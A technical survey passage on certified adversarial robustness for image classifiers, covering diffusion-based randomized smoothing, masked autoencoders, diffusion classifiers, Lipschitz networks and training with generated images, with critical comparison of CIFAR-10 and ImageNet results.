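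The practical weak point is the network that predicts the noise level, because its vote uses noise at σ = 1.0. Even an image that would be easy to classify at σ = 0.25 first depends on that noisier vote, and R_σ limits the final radius. To train this network, Sun and colleagues certified the training images at every allowed level and taught it which levels gave large radii. They also penalised predictions that varied with the noise, which slightly reduced accuracy at small radii but increased R_σ.

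The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages, with 10,000 copies per image. Dual smoothing uses a fine-tuned classifier here, and the cascade uses Jeong and Shin's fine-tuned denoiser. The single-level systems are not fine-tuned.

| System | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| DDS, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
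| DDS, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Cascade | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over the cascade of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or about six percentage points each. Ordinary DDS at σ = 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius in the table except 2.0, which it cannot certify with the number of samples used. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where dual smoothing certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and ordinary DDS at σ = 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing certified 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for the cascade and 24.0% for DDS at σ = 1.0.

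Dual smoothing gives one system a wider range of radii than any single noise level, but so far it loses too much accuracy to recommend to anyone who cares mainly about radii below 1.5. A more accurate noise-level predictor or a better choice of levels could change that. With only noise levels 0.25 and 0.5 and no fine-tuning of the classifier, the method reached 78.4% clean accuracy and 48.4% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, much closer to the single-level systems. The proof also permits a different classifier at each level, so a user could combine one specialised for small radii with another for large ones.

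Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for one noise level and an average of 20.2 for the cascade. Preparing the training labels on ImageNet took 128 GPUs about 42 hours, or 5,400 GPU-hours. The noise-level predictor was trained only on benchmark images, but the classifiers were the pretrained transformers from DDS, so the whole system relies on outside data as much as DDS does.

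### Spreading the noise over many steps

The method of Shpilevskiy and colleagues doesn't add noise to the image once and then remove it. It starts from pure noise and runs the reverse diffusion process, pulling each intermediate estimate towards the original image. If x̂ is the current clean estimate and s the strength of the pull, the process replaces x̂ with

(1 − s)x̂ + sx

and then adds fresh noise before the next step. The noise hides part of what the step revealed about x. Later steps can take account of what earlier ones produced, which ordinary DDS can't do.

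The proof treats each step as a noisy look at the image. Several looks at noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on reveal as much as a single look at noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

For example, four looks at a noise level of 2 are equivalent to one look at a noise level of 1. This rule comes from differential privacy, the mathematics of limiting what an output reveals about its input. The diffusion model sets the noise for each step and pixel as it goes, so nobody knows the sum in advance. A result called a privacy filter still guarantees the total, as long as the process keeps a running sum for each pixel and stops looking at the original before the sum exceeds 1/σ². Combining the pixels then gives Cohen and colleagues' two-sided radius, with the vote taken over complete runs of the process.

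The guarantee depends on this accounting. The printed algorithm starts each pixel's allowance at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1.0. At σ = 2.0, the printed version would reveal as much as ordinary noise at σ = 1.41 and overstate the radius by 41%. The reported results suggest that the experiments used the correct allowance, since accuracy was far lower at σ = 2.0 than at σ = 1.5. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should still use 1/σ² in place of the printed value.

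The best version without repeated runs switches to one-shot denoising once the allowance is used up. At radius zero on ImageNet, it certified 61.2% of images at σ = 1.0, 44.8% at σ = 1.5 and 31.2% at σ = 2.0, compared with 62.0%, 38.4% and 26.8% for DDS. In the plots, the basic guided method has a smaller advantage at larger radii. Continuing with ordinary reverse steps and voting over five runs certified 46.8% at σ = 1.5, only three images more than DensePure with five runs.

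The gain thus appears at noise levels above those in most published comparisons, and it requires much more computation. The process uses a schedule of 20 diffusion steps, compared with one pass for DDS, and voting adds further computation. The classifier is again BEiT-Large, so both methods use the same outside data.

### Getting more from the same votes

Delattre and colleagues tighten the calculation in two ways, without changing the networks or the noise. The first makes the two-sided radius practical when there are many classes. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20% at σ = 1.0, that radius is 0.36, while the one-sided formula certifies nothing. But a safe calculation for a thousand classes must divide α among a thousand confidence intervals, which makes each interval wider.

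Their class partitioning method reduces the number of intervals. It uses the first, small batch of noisy copies to identify the winner and the runner-up, and puts all other classes into one group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves the largest class out of the group and checks again. It then draws a fresh batch and computes one interval for each separate class and one for the group, usually three to five in total. A class can't have a larger share than its group, so an upper bound for the group covers every class in it.

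The guarantee still holds because the grouping doesn't depend on the second batch. Delattre and colleagues also found that earlier work had divided α by only two when computing the two-sided radius, and they give a counterexample in which the resulting intervals fail more often than claimed. Their method needs no extra passes through the network, no denoiser and no outside data. In their ImageNet plots, which use a noise-trained ResNet-50 and 10,000 copies, it is close to the better of the two standard calculations across most radii and somewhat ahead in between. They don't tabulate the gains. The method should help most under heavy noise, where many images lack a majority.

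Their second change uses information about the base classifier to rule out the flat cut, where the classifier jumps from one label to another at a boundary. If the output probability can change by at most L per unit of distance, the worst case must be a ramp at least 1/L wide. A ramp does less damage than a jump, so the certified radius grows. The gain is substantial when the ramp is wide compared with the noise and disappears when it is narrow. In their example, L is 4 and the noise level σ is 0.12, so the ramp is about twice as wide as σ.

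The theorem holds if L is a proven upper bound, but such bounds are rarely useful for ordinary networks. For a ResNet-110 trained at σ = 0.5, multiplying the bounds for all its layers gives almost 10 billion, which makes the ramp practically a jump. A search near test images found a value of 19, but a search can miss the steepest place, so its answer may be too low and the resulting radius too large. The reported curves use estimates of this kind, calculated at the image itself, not over the whole neighbourhood an attacker can reach. Delattre and colleagues therefore call them approximations, not exact guarantees.

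LiResNet, which is designed to have a small L, comes closer to what a real certificate needs, because its proven bound on L is 6, near the estimate of 4.8. Delattre and colleagues suggest that systems built on diffusion models also vary slowly near an image, but they measured only LiResNet and ResNet-110. To certify DDS this way, someone would have to prove a useful bound on L for its diffusion model and classifier, which together have hundreds of millions of parameters.

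### Replacing samples with a formula

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* speeds up certification by replacing most of the sampling with an analytic calculation. It uses a Laplace bridge, a standard approximation that converts a Gaussian distribution over a network's raw class scores into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. Working with this distribution takes far less computation than running a network 10,000 or 100,000 times.

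When sampling is used, the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any base classifier as long as the noisy copies are independent. An analytic calculation is faster, but it also needs an accurate description of what the noise does to the network's scores. Gaussian noise in the pixels doesn't generally produce Gaussian scores, because a neural network is not linear, and a diffusion model in front of the classifier complicates the relationship further.

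Small errors in the vote share change the radius most when the share is high. If the true share at σ = 1.0 is 99.5% and the formula gives 99.9%, the radius is 3.09 instead of 2.58. The original guarantee would hold only if the approximation error had a proven limit. Without one, the formula could still help to choose a noise level or select images worth certifying, but the final radius would come from fresh noisy copies and the usual confidence bound.

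## One network for noisy images in place of two

Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of the classifier because they wanted to certify a classifier that nobody could retrain. A defender who is free to train a new classifier can train a single network to label noisy images directly. Cohen and colleagues did this in 2019 using labelled images alone, and DDS later surpassed their results. Since 2022, several groups have returned to a single network, borrowing the tasks used to train denoisers and diffusion models. Each of these networks is another base classifier, so certification works as before.

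### Denoising masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder is a network that learns about images by filling in missing parts, which requires no labels. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, add noise to the parts that remain visible. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 to a training photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.
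2. Cut it into 196 square patches and hide three quarters of them, which leaves 49.
3. Pass the 49 noisy patches through an encoder, a vision transformer that turns them into features.
4. Pass the features to a decoder, a smaller transformer that reconstructs the whole clean photograph.
5. Update both networks to reduce the mean squared error over all 196 patches.

An ordinary masked autoencoder computes the error on the hidden patches only. Wu and colleagues include the visible patches because the network also has to denoise them. They keep the decoder small so that the encoder has to do most of the reconstruction and denoising. They discard the decoder after pretraining, so the finished system never produces a denoised image. Pretraining used only the 1.28 million ImageNet-1k training images, with 1,100 passes through them for an 87-million-parameter encoder and 1,600 for a 304-million-parameter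 one.

Wu and colleagues then add an output layer and fine-tune the network on labelled noisy images, separately for each noise level. Let F(x + ε) be the class probabilities for one noisy copy and F̂(x) their average over the noise. The loss is

E[−log F_y(x + ε)] + λE[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + ε))] + μH(F̂(x)).

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, called consistency regularization, penalises predictions that vary from one noisy copy to the next, and this penalty matters most at large radii. H is the entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many classes. The third term penalises high entropy, which discourages the network from reaching consistency through uncertain predictions.

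The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| System | Networks | Outside images | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising masked autoencoder, 87M | 1 | No | 69.6 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, 304M | 1 | No | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| DDS | 2 | Yes | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
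| FT-CADIS | 2 | Yes | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | – |
| DiffSmooth with BEiT-Large | 2 | Yes | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

The larger autoencoder beats the original DDS at every radius, with about a third of the parameters and no outside images. Its lead grows from 2.5 points at radius 0.5 to more than 14 at radius 3.0, so it doesn't share DDS's weakness under heavy noise. Against Sun and colleagues' more recent DDS scores, the autoencoder leads by about 12 points at radius 1.0 and 19 at 1.5. DDS is ahead only in clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, with 82.8% against 81.7%.

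DiffSmooth is the strongest of the two-network systems in the table. It leads the autoencoder by 3.6 points at radius 0.5, roughly ties with it at 1.0 and 1.5, and trails by a few points at larger radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues' fine-tuned system scores about the same, but on only 100 photographs. Jang and colleagues state that FT-CADIS outperforms all existing methods at every ImageNet radius, but their comparison omits the masked autoencoders, which had appeared two years earlier. The larger autoencoder scores higher than FT-CADIS at all four radii that both groups report, though its two-point leads at 0.5 and 2.0 could be due to chance.

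### How much the denoising contributes

To test whether the noise in pretraining helps, Wu and colleagues compared their encoder with a published masked autoencoder of the same size pretrained on clean patches. They first froze both encoders and trained only a linear output layer on each. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the encoder pretrained with noise certified 45.3% of images, and the one pretrained without it certified 13.3%. The encoder pretrained with noise also did better at σ = 0.5, a stronger noise level than any used in its pretraining, certifying 16.7% of images against 6.9%.

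The difference nearly disappears when fine-tuning updates all the weights. The next table gives certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.5 for the 87-million-parameter encoders after full fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning uses only the first term of the loss.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Plain | 72.2 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 37.7 |
| Masking and noise | Plain | 72.6 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
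| Masking | With consistency | 72.0 | 64.1 | 55.9 | 46.2 |
| Masking and noise | With consistency | 73.0 | 64.8 | 57.9 | 47.8 |

At radius 1.5, noise in pretraining adds about two points and consistency regularization adds about eight. The two-point differences are small for a test on 1,000 images, although they are all positive. An ordinary masked autoencoder with consistency fine-tuning already certifies more images than DDS at radii 1.0 and 1.5. So most of the method's improvement at these radii comes from a well-pretrained transformer and a loss suited to smoothing, and only a little comes from learning to denoise.

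The encoder's size affects certified accuracy more than the denoising task does. Replacing the 87-million-parameter encoder with the larger one, which also trained for longer, adds between four and seven points at every radius. Longer training alone has a smaller effect. Extending the smaller encoder's pretraining from 700 to 1,100 passes raised certified accuracy by 2.4 points at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0.

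Fine-tuning a separate network for each noise level is less convenient than using DDS, but may not be necessary. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one network on noise levels drawn at random between 0 and 0.75. It certified 66.1% of images at radius 0.5 when tested at σ = 0.25, and 35.5% at radius 1.0 when tested at σ = 0.5. The networks fine-tuned for those individual levels certified 65.3% and 34.7%.

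### Moving to CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller ImageNet encoder for CIFAR-10, enlarging the 32-pixel images to 224 pixels. This makes ImageNet external data, and they mark the result as using it. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with 100,000 noisy copies per image. The first row is for a network with 1.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 alone with consistency regularization.

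| System | Outside images | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small consistency-trained network | No | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| DDS, classifier fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | Yes | 79.2 | 64.6 | 47.3 | 36.1 |
| Masked autoencoder, pretraining continued on CIFAR-10 | Yes | 80.8 | 67.1 | 49.7 | 37.7 |

Another 50 passes of pretraining, on CIFAR-10 images, improve the autoencoder's results at every radius and put it slightly ahead of DDS. Its advantage over the small network is 12 points at radius 0.25 but disappears by radius 1.0, even though it has fifty times as many parameters and uses more than a million outside photographs. One possible reason is that heavy noise hides so much of a 32-pixel image that better features make little difference.

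### Classifying with the diffusion model alone

Unlike the masked autoencoder, which drops the diffusion model, a diffusion classifier uses the diffusion model itself to label the image and needs no separate classifier. The model must be class-conditional, meaning that it takes a class label as an extra input when denoising. The classifier adds noise to an image and denoises it once for each possible label. If the image shows a frog, the label "frog" should help the model reconstruct it, and "truck" should not.

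The comparison has a basis in probability. Let h(x_t, σ_t, y) be the network's estimate of the clean image x, given a copy x_t with noise at level σ_t and the label y. Diffusion models satisfy a bound of the form

log p(x | y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖²,

where the weights w_t and the constant C are the same for every class. The right-hand side, called the evidence lower bound, serves as the score for class y. By Bayes' theorem, if all classes are equally common beforehand, the probability of class y is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all classes.

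Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first proved that these probabilities can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. This limit gives a certificate without smoothing, but the certificate is weak because it assumes the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the attacked one. It cannot certify a radius above 0.39, and the average radius was 0.156.

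Randomized smoothing gives larger radii but requires a base classifier for noisy images, while the bound above applies to clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived a bound for the probability of an already noisy image. Call its noise level a, and let b and c be two neighbouring higher levels, with a < b < c. The program adds noise to x_a to produce x_c, then compares two estimates of the image at level b. One estimate uses the known image x_a:

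[(c² − b²)x_a + (b² − a²)x_c] / (c² − a²).

The other uses only x_c and the network's guess for class y:

[(c² − b²)h(x_c, c, y) + b²x_c] / c².

The score for class y rises as the weighted squared difference between them, summed over the noise levels above a, gets smaller. Chen and colleagues call this the exact posterior version. A practical weakness is that they could not derive the weights that would give the best classification.

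Their second version, the approximate posterior classifier, first denoises x_a in one pass without a label. It then compares the result with the class-specific reconstructions from higher noise levels, using the distance

Σ [(c − b)/c³] · ‖h(x_a, a) − h(x_c, c, y)‖².

Chen and colleagues show that this works like an average over many exact classifiers and requires one extra network pass. Both versions replace a true probability with a bound or an approximation, which can lower accuracy but leaves the certificate valid.

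### What diffusion classifiers achieve

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Chen and colleagues took the figures for DDS and DensePure from Xiao and colleagues. The third row shows a simpler alternative that denoises an image and then classifies it with an ordinary diffusion classifier.

| System | Outside images | r = 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, rerun | Yes | 73.8 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
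| DensePure | Yes | 76.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Denoising, then diffusion classifier | No | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| Exact version, 100 timesteps | No | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| Approximate version, 100 timesteps | No | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| Approximate version, 1,000 timesteps | No | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

At radius 0.5, the best version had a certified accuracy of 70.7%, about six points more than DensePure, and its clean accuracy was 91.2%. It used a single published diffusion model and no images from outside CIFAR-10. The exact version is less convincing because it beats the simpler alternative at radius 0.25 but falls behind it at 0.75 and 1.0.

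Chen and colleagues tested on 512 images, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points. The lead of four to six points over DensePure is probably real, but its size is uncertain. They also used 10,000 noisy copies per image, while the earlier methods used 100,000. Using fewer copies puts the diffusion classifier at a disadvantage, particularly near the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify, as at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25.

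On ImageNet they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, because they had no class-conditional diffusion model for larger ones, and used only 1,000 copies per image. At radius 0.5, the approximate version certified 38.3% of images, compared with 30.7% for DDS with a small classifier and no outside images. At radius 1.0, it certified 32.8%, compared with 18.6% for DensePure.

These scores are lower than the usual ImageNet results, but the images are much smaller. By Cohen and colleagues' averaging argument, a certified radius of 1.0 at 64 pixels becomes 4.0 at 256 pixels, if averaging the large photographs produces the same small images. The 32.8% score would then apply at radius 4.0 and exceed any score that the full-size systems reach at radius 3.0. Someone would need to test the system on more than 512 full-size photographs before treating this as a record.

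### The cost of trying every class

A diffusion classifier runs the network for every noisy copy, every timestep and every class. Chen and colleagues put the total for one CIFAR-10 image at 10⁸ network evaluations with 100 timesteps and 10⁹ with 1,000. But their settings of 10,000 copies, 100 timesteps and 10 classes give 10⁷, a tenth of the published total, which would be correct for 100,000 copies. Even by the lower count, the most accurate version, with 1,000 timesteps, needs 10⁸ evaluations per image. At the 825 images a second that DDS processed on an A100, this would take about 34 hours.

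Two changes reduce the work. The first is to use the same noisy images for every class. If "frog" and "cat" each receive different random noise, the difference between their reconstruction errors depends partly on which noise was easier to remove. Sharing the noise removes much of this variation, so the program can average over fewer timesteps. Chen and colleagues found that eight were enough to maintain accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they report a tenfold reduction in work overall. With eight timesteps, certifying one image from 10,000 copies takes 800,000 evaluations, or about 16 minutes at the same speed. DDS would need 12 seconds. Using fewer timesteps may also lower the certified scores somewhat, since going from 100 to 1,000 still added 3.7 points at radius 0.75.

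The second change, a method called sift-and-refine, matters when there are many classes. It makes a quick estimate for every class, discards the unlikely ones, and uses the remaining computation on the few that are left. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so without sift-and-refine each noisy copy would need a hundred times as many class-specific passes as on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues report that the method reduces computation on ImageNet a thousandfold.

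### Learning features along the diffusion path

Robust representation consistency models, introduced in 2025, avoid both the second network and the repeated passes. They train a classifier's features using the path that a diffusion model follows from a noisy image to a clean one, but do not generate images.

The training task is contrastive, which means that the network learns which inputs belong together. Two neighbouring points on the path of one photograph form a matching pair, and points from other photographs are the mismatches. If u and v are the features of a matching pair and v_j runs over all the candidates, a standard loss for such a task is

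−log [exp(s(u, v)/κ) / Σ_j exp(s(u, v_j)/κ)],

where s measures similarity and κ controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. The loss is small when u resembles v more than it resembles the features of any other photograph.

The two images in each pair differ only slightly in noise, so the network can easily learn to give them similar features. The pairs form a chain from nearly pure noise to the clean image, so a network that matches every pair gives the noisiest image much the same features as the clean one. It learns to ignore the noise without reconstructing the image. The consistency models that Li and colleagues used as denoisers rely on the same idea, but they output an image. After fine-tuning for classification, the new network labels each noisy copy in one pass.

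On ImageNet, the developers report higher certified accuracy than diffusion-based methods at every radius they tested. The gain averages 5.3% and rises to 11.6% at larger radii. They also report that inference takes less computation, by a factor of 85 on average. This is plausible, since *DiffSmooth*'s timings imply that removing the denoiser alone would make certification with a ResNet-50 about 50 times faster. Masked autoencoders also need no separate denoiser. The 5.3% average gain doesn't, however, show that the method outperforms the larger masked autoencoder, which beats the original DDS by about 11 points on average over the five radii tabulated above.

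### Single-network results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer smoothing methods still score below the 2022 autoencoder. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a network that combines convolutions with randomised attention. At σ = 0.5, the network certifies 32.7% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, with 72.3% clean accuracy. This is the best score in the paper's own comparison, but it is 21 points below the larger autoencoder and five below the original DDS. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 12.5% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. The standard ceiling for 100,000 copies is a radius of 1.91, so this result requires either more copies or a different certificate.

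*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead bases its certificate on how images cluster in the feature space of a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 it reports certified accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These exceed the best diffusion classifier's scores, by 7.5 points at radius 0.5. However, the pretrained network may have been trained on images outside CIFAR-10, so the gain may not come from the certificate. On ImageNet the method beats the other baselines in its comparison but trails the diffusion-based systems, though it runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based systems.

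Other researchers use the features inside a diffusion model without seeking a certificate. Yagoda and Abu-Hussein (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, freeze an off-the-shelf diffusion model and train small classifiers and object detectors on its features. These take little compute to train and resist attacks to a useful degree, but their accuracy on both clean and attacked images remains below that of the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion features only as a guide during adversarial training. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it needs no more compute than any other network of its size. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, robustness to attacks improved when training combined this guidance with images generated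 by a diffusion model.

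## Training on images that a diffusion model generates

A diffusion model can also generate extra images for training the classifier. The trained classifier then runs without a denoiser, so the diffusion model adds no computation at prediction time. Most work on generated data in certified training uses a certificate that, unlike randomized smoothing, needs only a single pass through the network and no noise.

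### Generated data in adversarial training

The method began with adversarial training, which yields no certificate. Several groups had found that adversarial training works much better with more images. Their extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its maintainers later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, looked for a replacement that needed no outside images. On CIFAR-10 their method has three steps:

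1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 training images.
2. Draw a million or more images from the generative model and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Train the robust classifier on a mixture of real and generated images.

The last step minimises

α · L(real images, true labels) + (1 − α) · L(generated images, assigned labels),

where L is the loss under the worst perturbation that a search finds near each image, and α sets the weight of the real images.

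Gowal and colleagues mainly measured perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. At a limit of 8/255, the best earlier network withstood attacks on 57.1% of CIFAR-10 test images without outside data and 65.9% with it. A network of the same size reached 63.6% with a million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. With 100 million images and longer training, it reached 66.1%, slightly more than the network trained on real outside images. The benefit on ImageNet was less than one percentage point.

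### A certificate from a limited rate of change

The certified version of this work mostly uses Lipschitz networks. Let F map an image to a list of class scores. F is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of images,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The scores then change at most L times as fast as the image does. If y is the winning class, its label is safe within the radius

R = (F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x)) / (√2 · L).

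The √2 accounts for the worst case, in which a perturbation lowers the top class's score and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. For example, with L = 1 and a gap of 0.4 between the top two scores, the certified radius is 0.28.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network, but for ordinary networks, such as Delattre and colleagues' ResNet-110, the product is far too large to be useful. Lipschitz networks therefore use layers that cannot increase distances, often with orthogonal weight matrices, and a training loss that encourages wide gaps between scores.

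A Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty, unlike a smoothing certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that the two are closely related, because smoothing also limits how fast the margin can change. Smoothing gets this limit from the noise, but a Lipschitz network must be designed to have it. Standard attention layers, the core of a transformer, have no such limit, so most of the pretrained classifiers that DDS relies on cannot be certified this way.

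The certainty also depends on L being correct. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. They describe a formal check of one published implementation that found exploitable errors of this sort.

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which is much smaller than the radii in most smoothing papers.

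### Gains in certified accuracy

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested generated data on four network designs in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), and extended the study a year later in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. The generated images came from EDM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. It has the same design as the 18-step sampler that Carlini and colleagues tried. Each pass of classifier training used 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated, so it took no longer than a pass on real images alone.

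The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the same number of passes in both columns.

| Network | Norm and radius | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.39 | 69.05 |
| GloroNet, large | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21 | 68.12 |
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72 | 41.32 |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.50 | 41.78 |
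| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.00 | 37.53 |

The largest gain, 5.28 points, is for SortNet without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, and SortNet needs it when trained on real images alone. The gain is only about two points over the best SortNet trained without generated images, and 1.39 points over the best previously published result. The improvement for LOT is more convincing, at 3.95 points over the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration once and estimate that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can shift a result by 0.5 to 1 point.

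On CIFAR-100, generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.2% to 17.3%, while the two ℓ2 networks gained 2.5 and 3.6 points. But generated images made results much worse with convex bound propagation, a kind of certified training that tracks the range of values each layer could produce.

Using more than a million generated images made little difference. The large LOT network certified 68.93% with one million, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. The 2023 paper described one million as usually not optimal, but the later one calls the gains beyond that point mostly negligible, which better fits these results. The network processes 21 million generated images over 600 passes, so each image appears about 21 times with a pool of one million and about twice with a pool of ten million. The extra repetition with the smaller pool did no measurable harm.

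Altstidl and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training, where Gowal and colleagues gained about 2.5 points when they went from one million to 100 million images. But Gowal and colleagues also trained five times as long on the larger set, which makes the contrast less clear.

### Better generators and larger networks

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) varied how they generated images and used them. IDDPM, the older generator in their comparison, is the Nichol and Dhariwal design that DDS uses as its denoiser on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, with the same network design throughout.

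| Generator | Filtered | Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | No | 1 to 1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| EDM | No | 1 to 1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 to 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 to 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | Yes | Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Of the 8.9 points gained on CIFAR-10, 6.4 come from adding images from the older generator. EDM's images are more realistic, with an FID of 1.79 against 3.27, but add only another half a point. Increasing the share of generated images adds 1.6. Filtering removes the 20% of images whose labels a separate classifier, pretrained on 940 million outside images, rates least plausible. Filtering helps more on CIFAR-100, where the generator more often produces an image that doesn't match its intended label.

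The full system's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.1 points higher than that of the same group's previous network, which had already used generated images. Hu and colleagues attribute 5.6 of those points to changes to the network and 2.5 to better use of generated images.

Their network also came close to DDS at one of the larger radii, certifying 35.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, compared with 35.5% for DDS with a fine-tuned classifier. DDS was well ahead at smaller radii, with 65.5% against 52.2% at radius 0.5.

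*LipNeXt* (January 2026) reports larger gains with larger networks. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The generated images come from Hu and colleagues.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
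| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For the 256-million-parameter network, the benefit of generated images grows from 6 points at the smallest radius to almost 12 at the largest. Quadrupling the network's size without generated images improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, while doubling its size again with them improved every score.

Progress on ImageNet has been slower. With generated images, the certified accuracy of BRONet, another Lipschitz network, rose from 37.6% to 40.7% at radius 36/255. The largest LipNeXt network, with two billion parameters, reached 41.2% without generated images. A version of LipNeXt trained for radius 1.0 certified 22.4% at that radius, while DDS certified 54.3% in its original test.

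### Why robust classifiers need so much data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that learning a robust classifier can take vastly more data than learning an accurate one. Their proof uses an artificial dataset in which every coordinate of an example except the last is randomly +1 or −1. An arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each combination of these coordinates, and the last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign gives the label.

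An ordinary classifier can always be right by using only the last coordinate. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule itself. With 17 coordinates there are 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. On the rest, no learning algorithm can do better than guessing, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

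CIFAR-10 has a similar but much less extreme property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, which left only 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still labelled 85% of test images correctly. A Lipschitz network certified 9%, about the same as guessing. Ordinary classifiers can therefore use many faint patterns that robust classifiers can't, because small perturbations would erase those patterns.

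To measure the effect of real data, Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over smaller subsets to keep the computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. They suggest that accuracy may grow logarithmically because only a few similar training images matter for each test image. The chance that the nth training image is one of them would then fall roughly as 1/n, and the sum of those chances would grow like log n.

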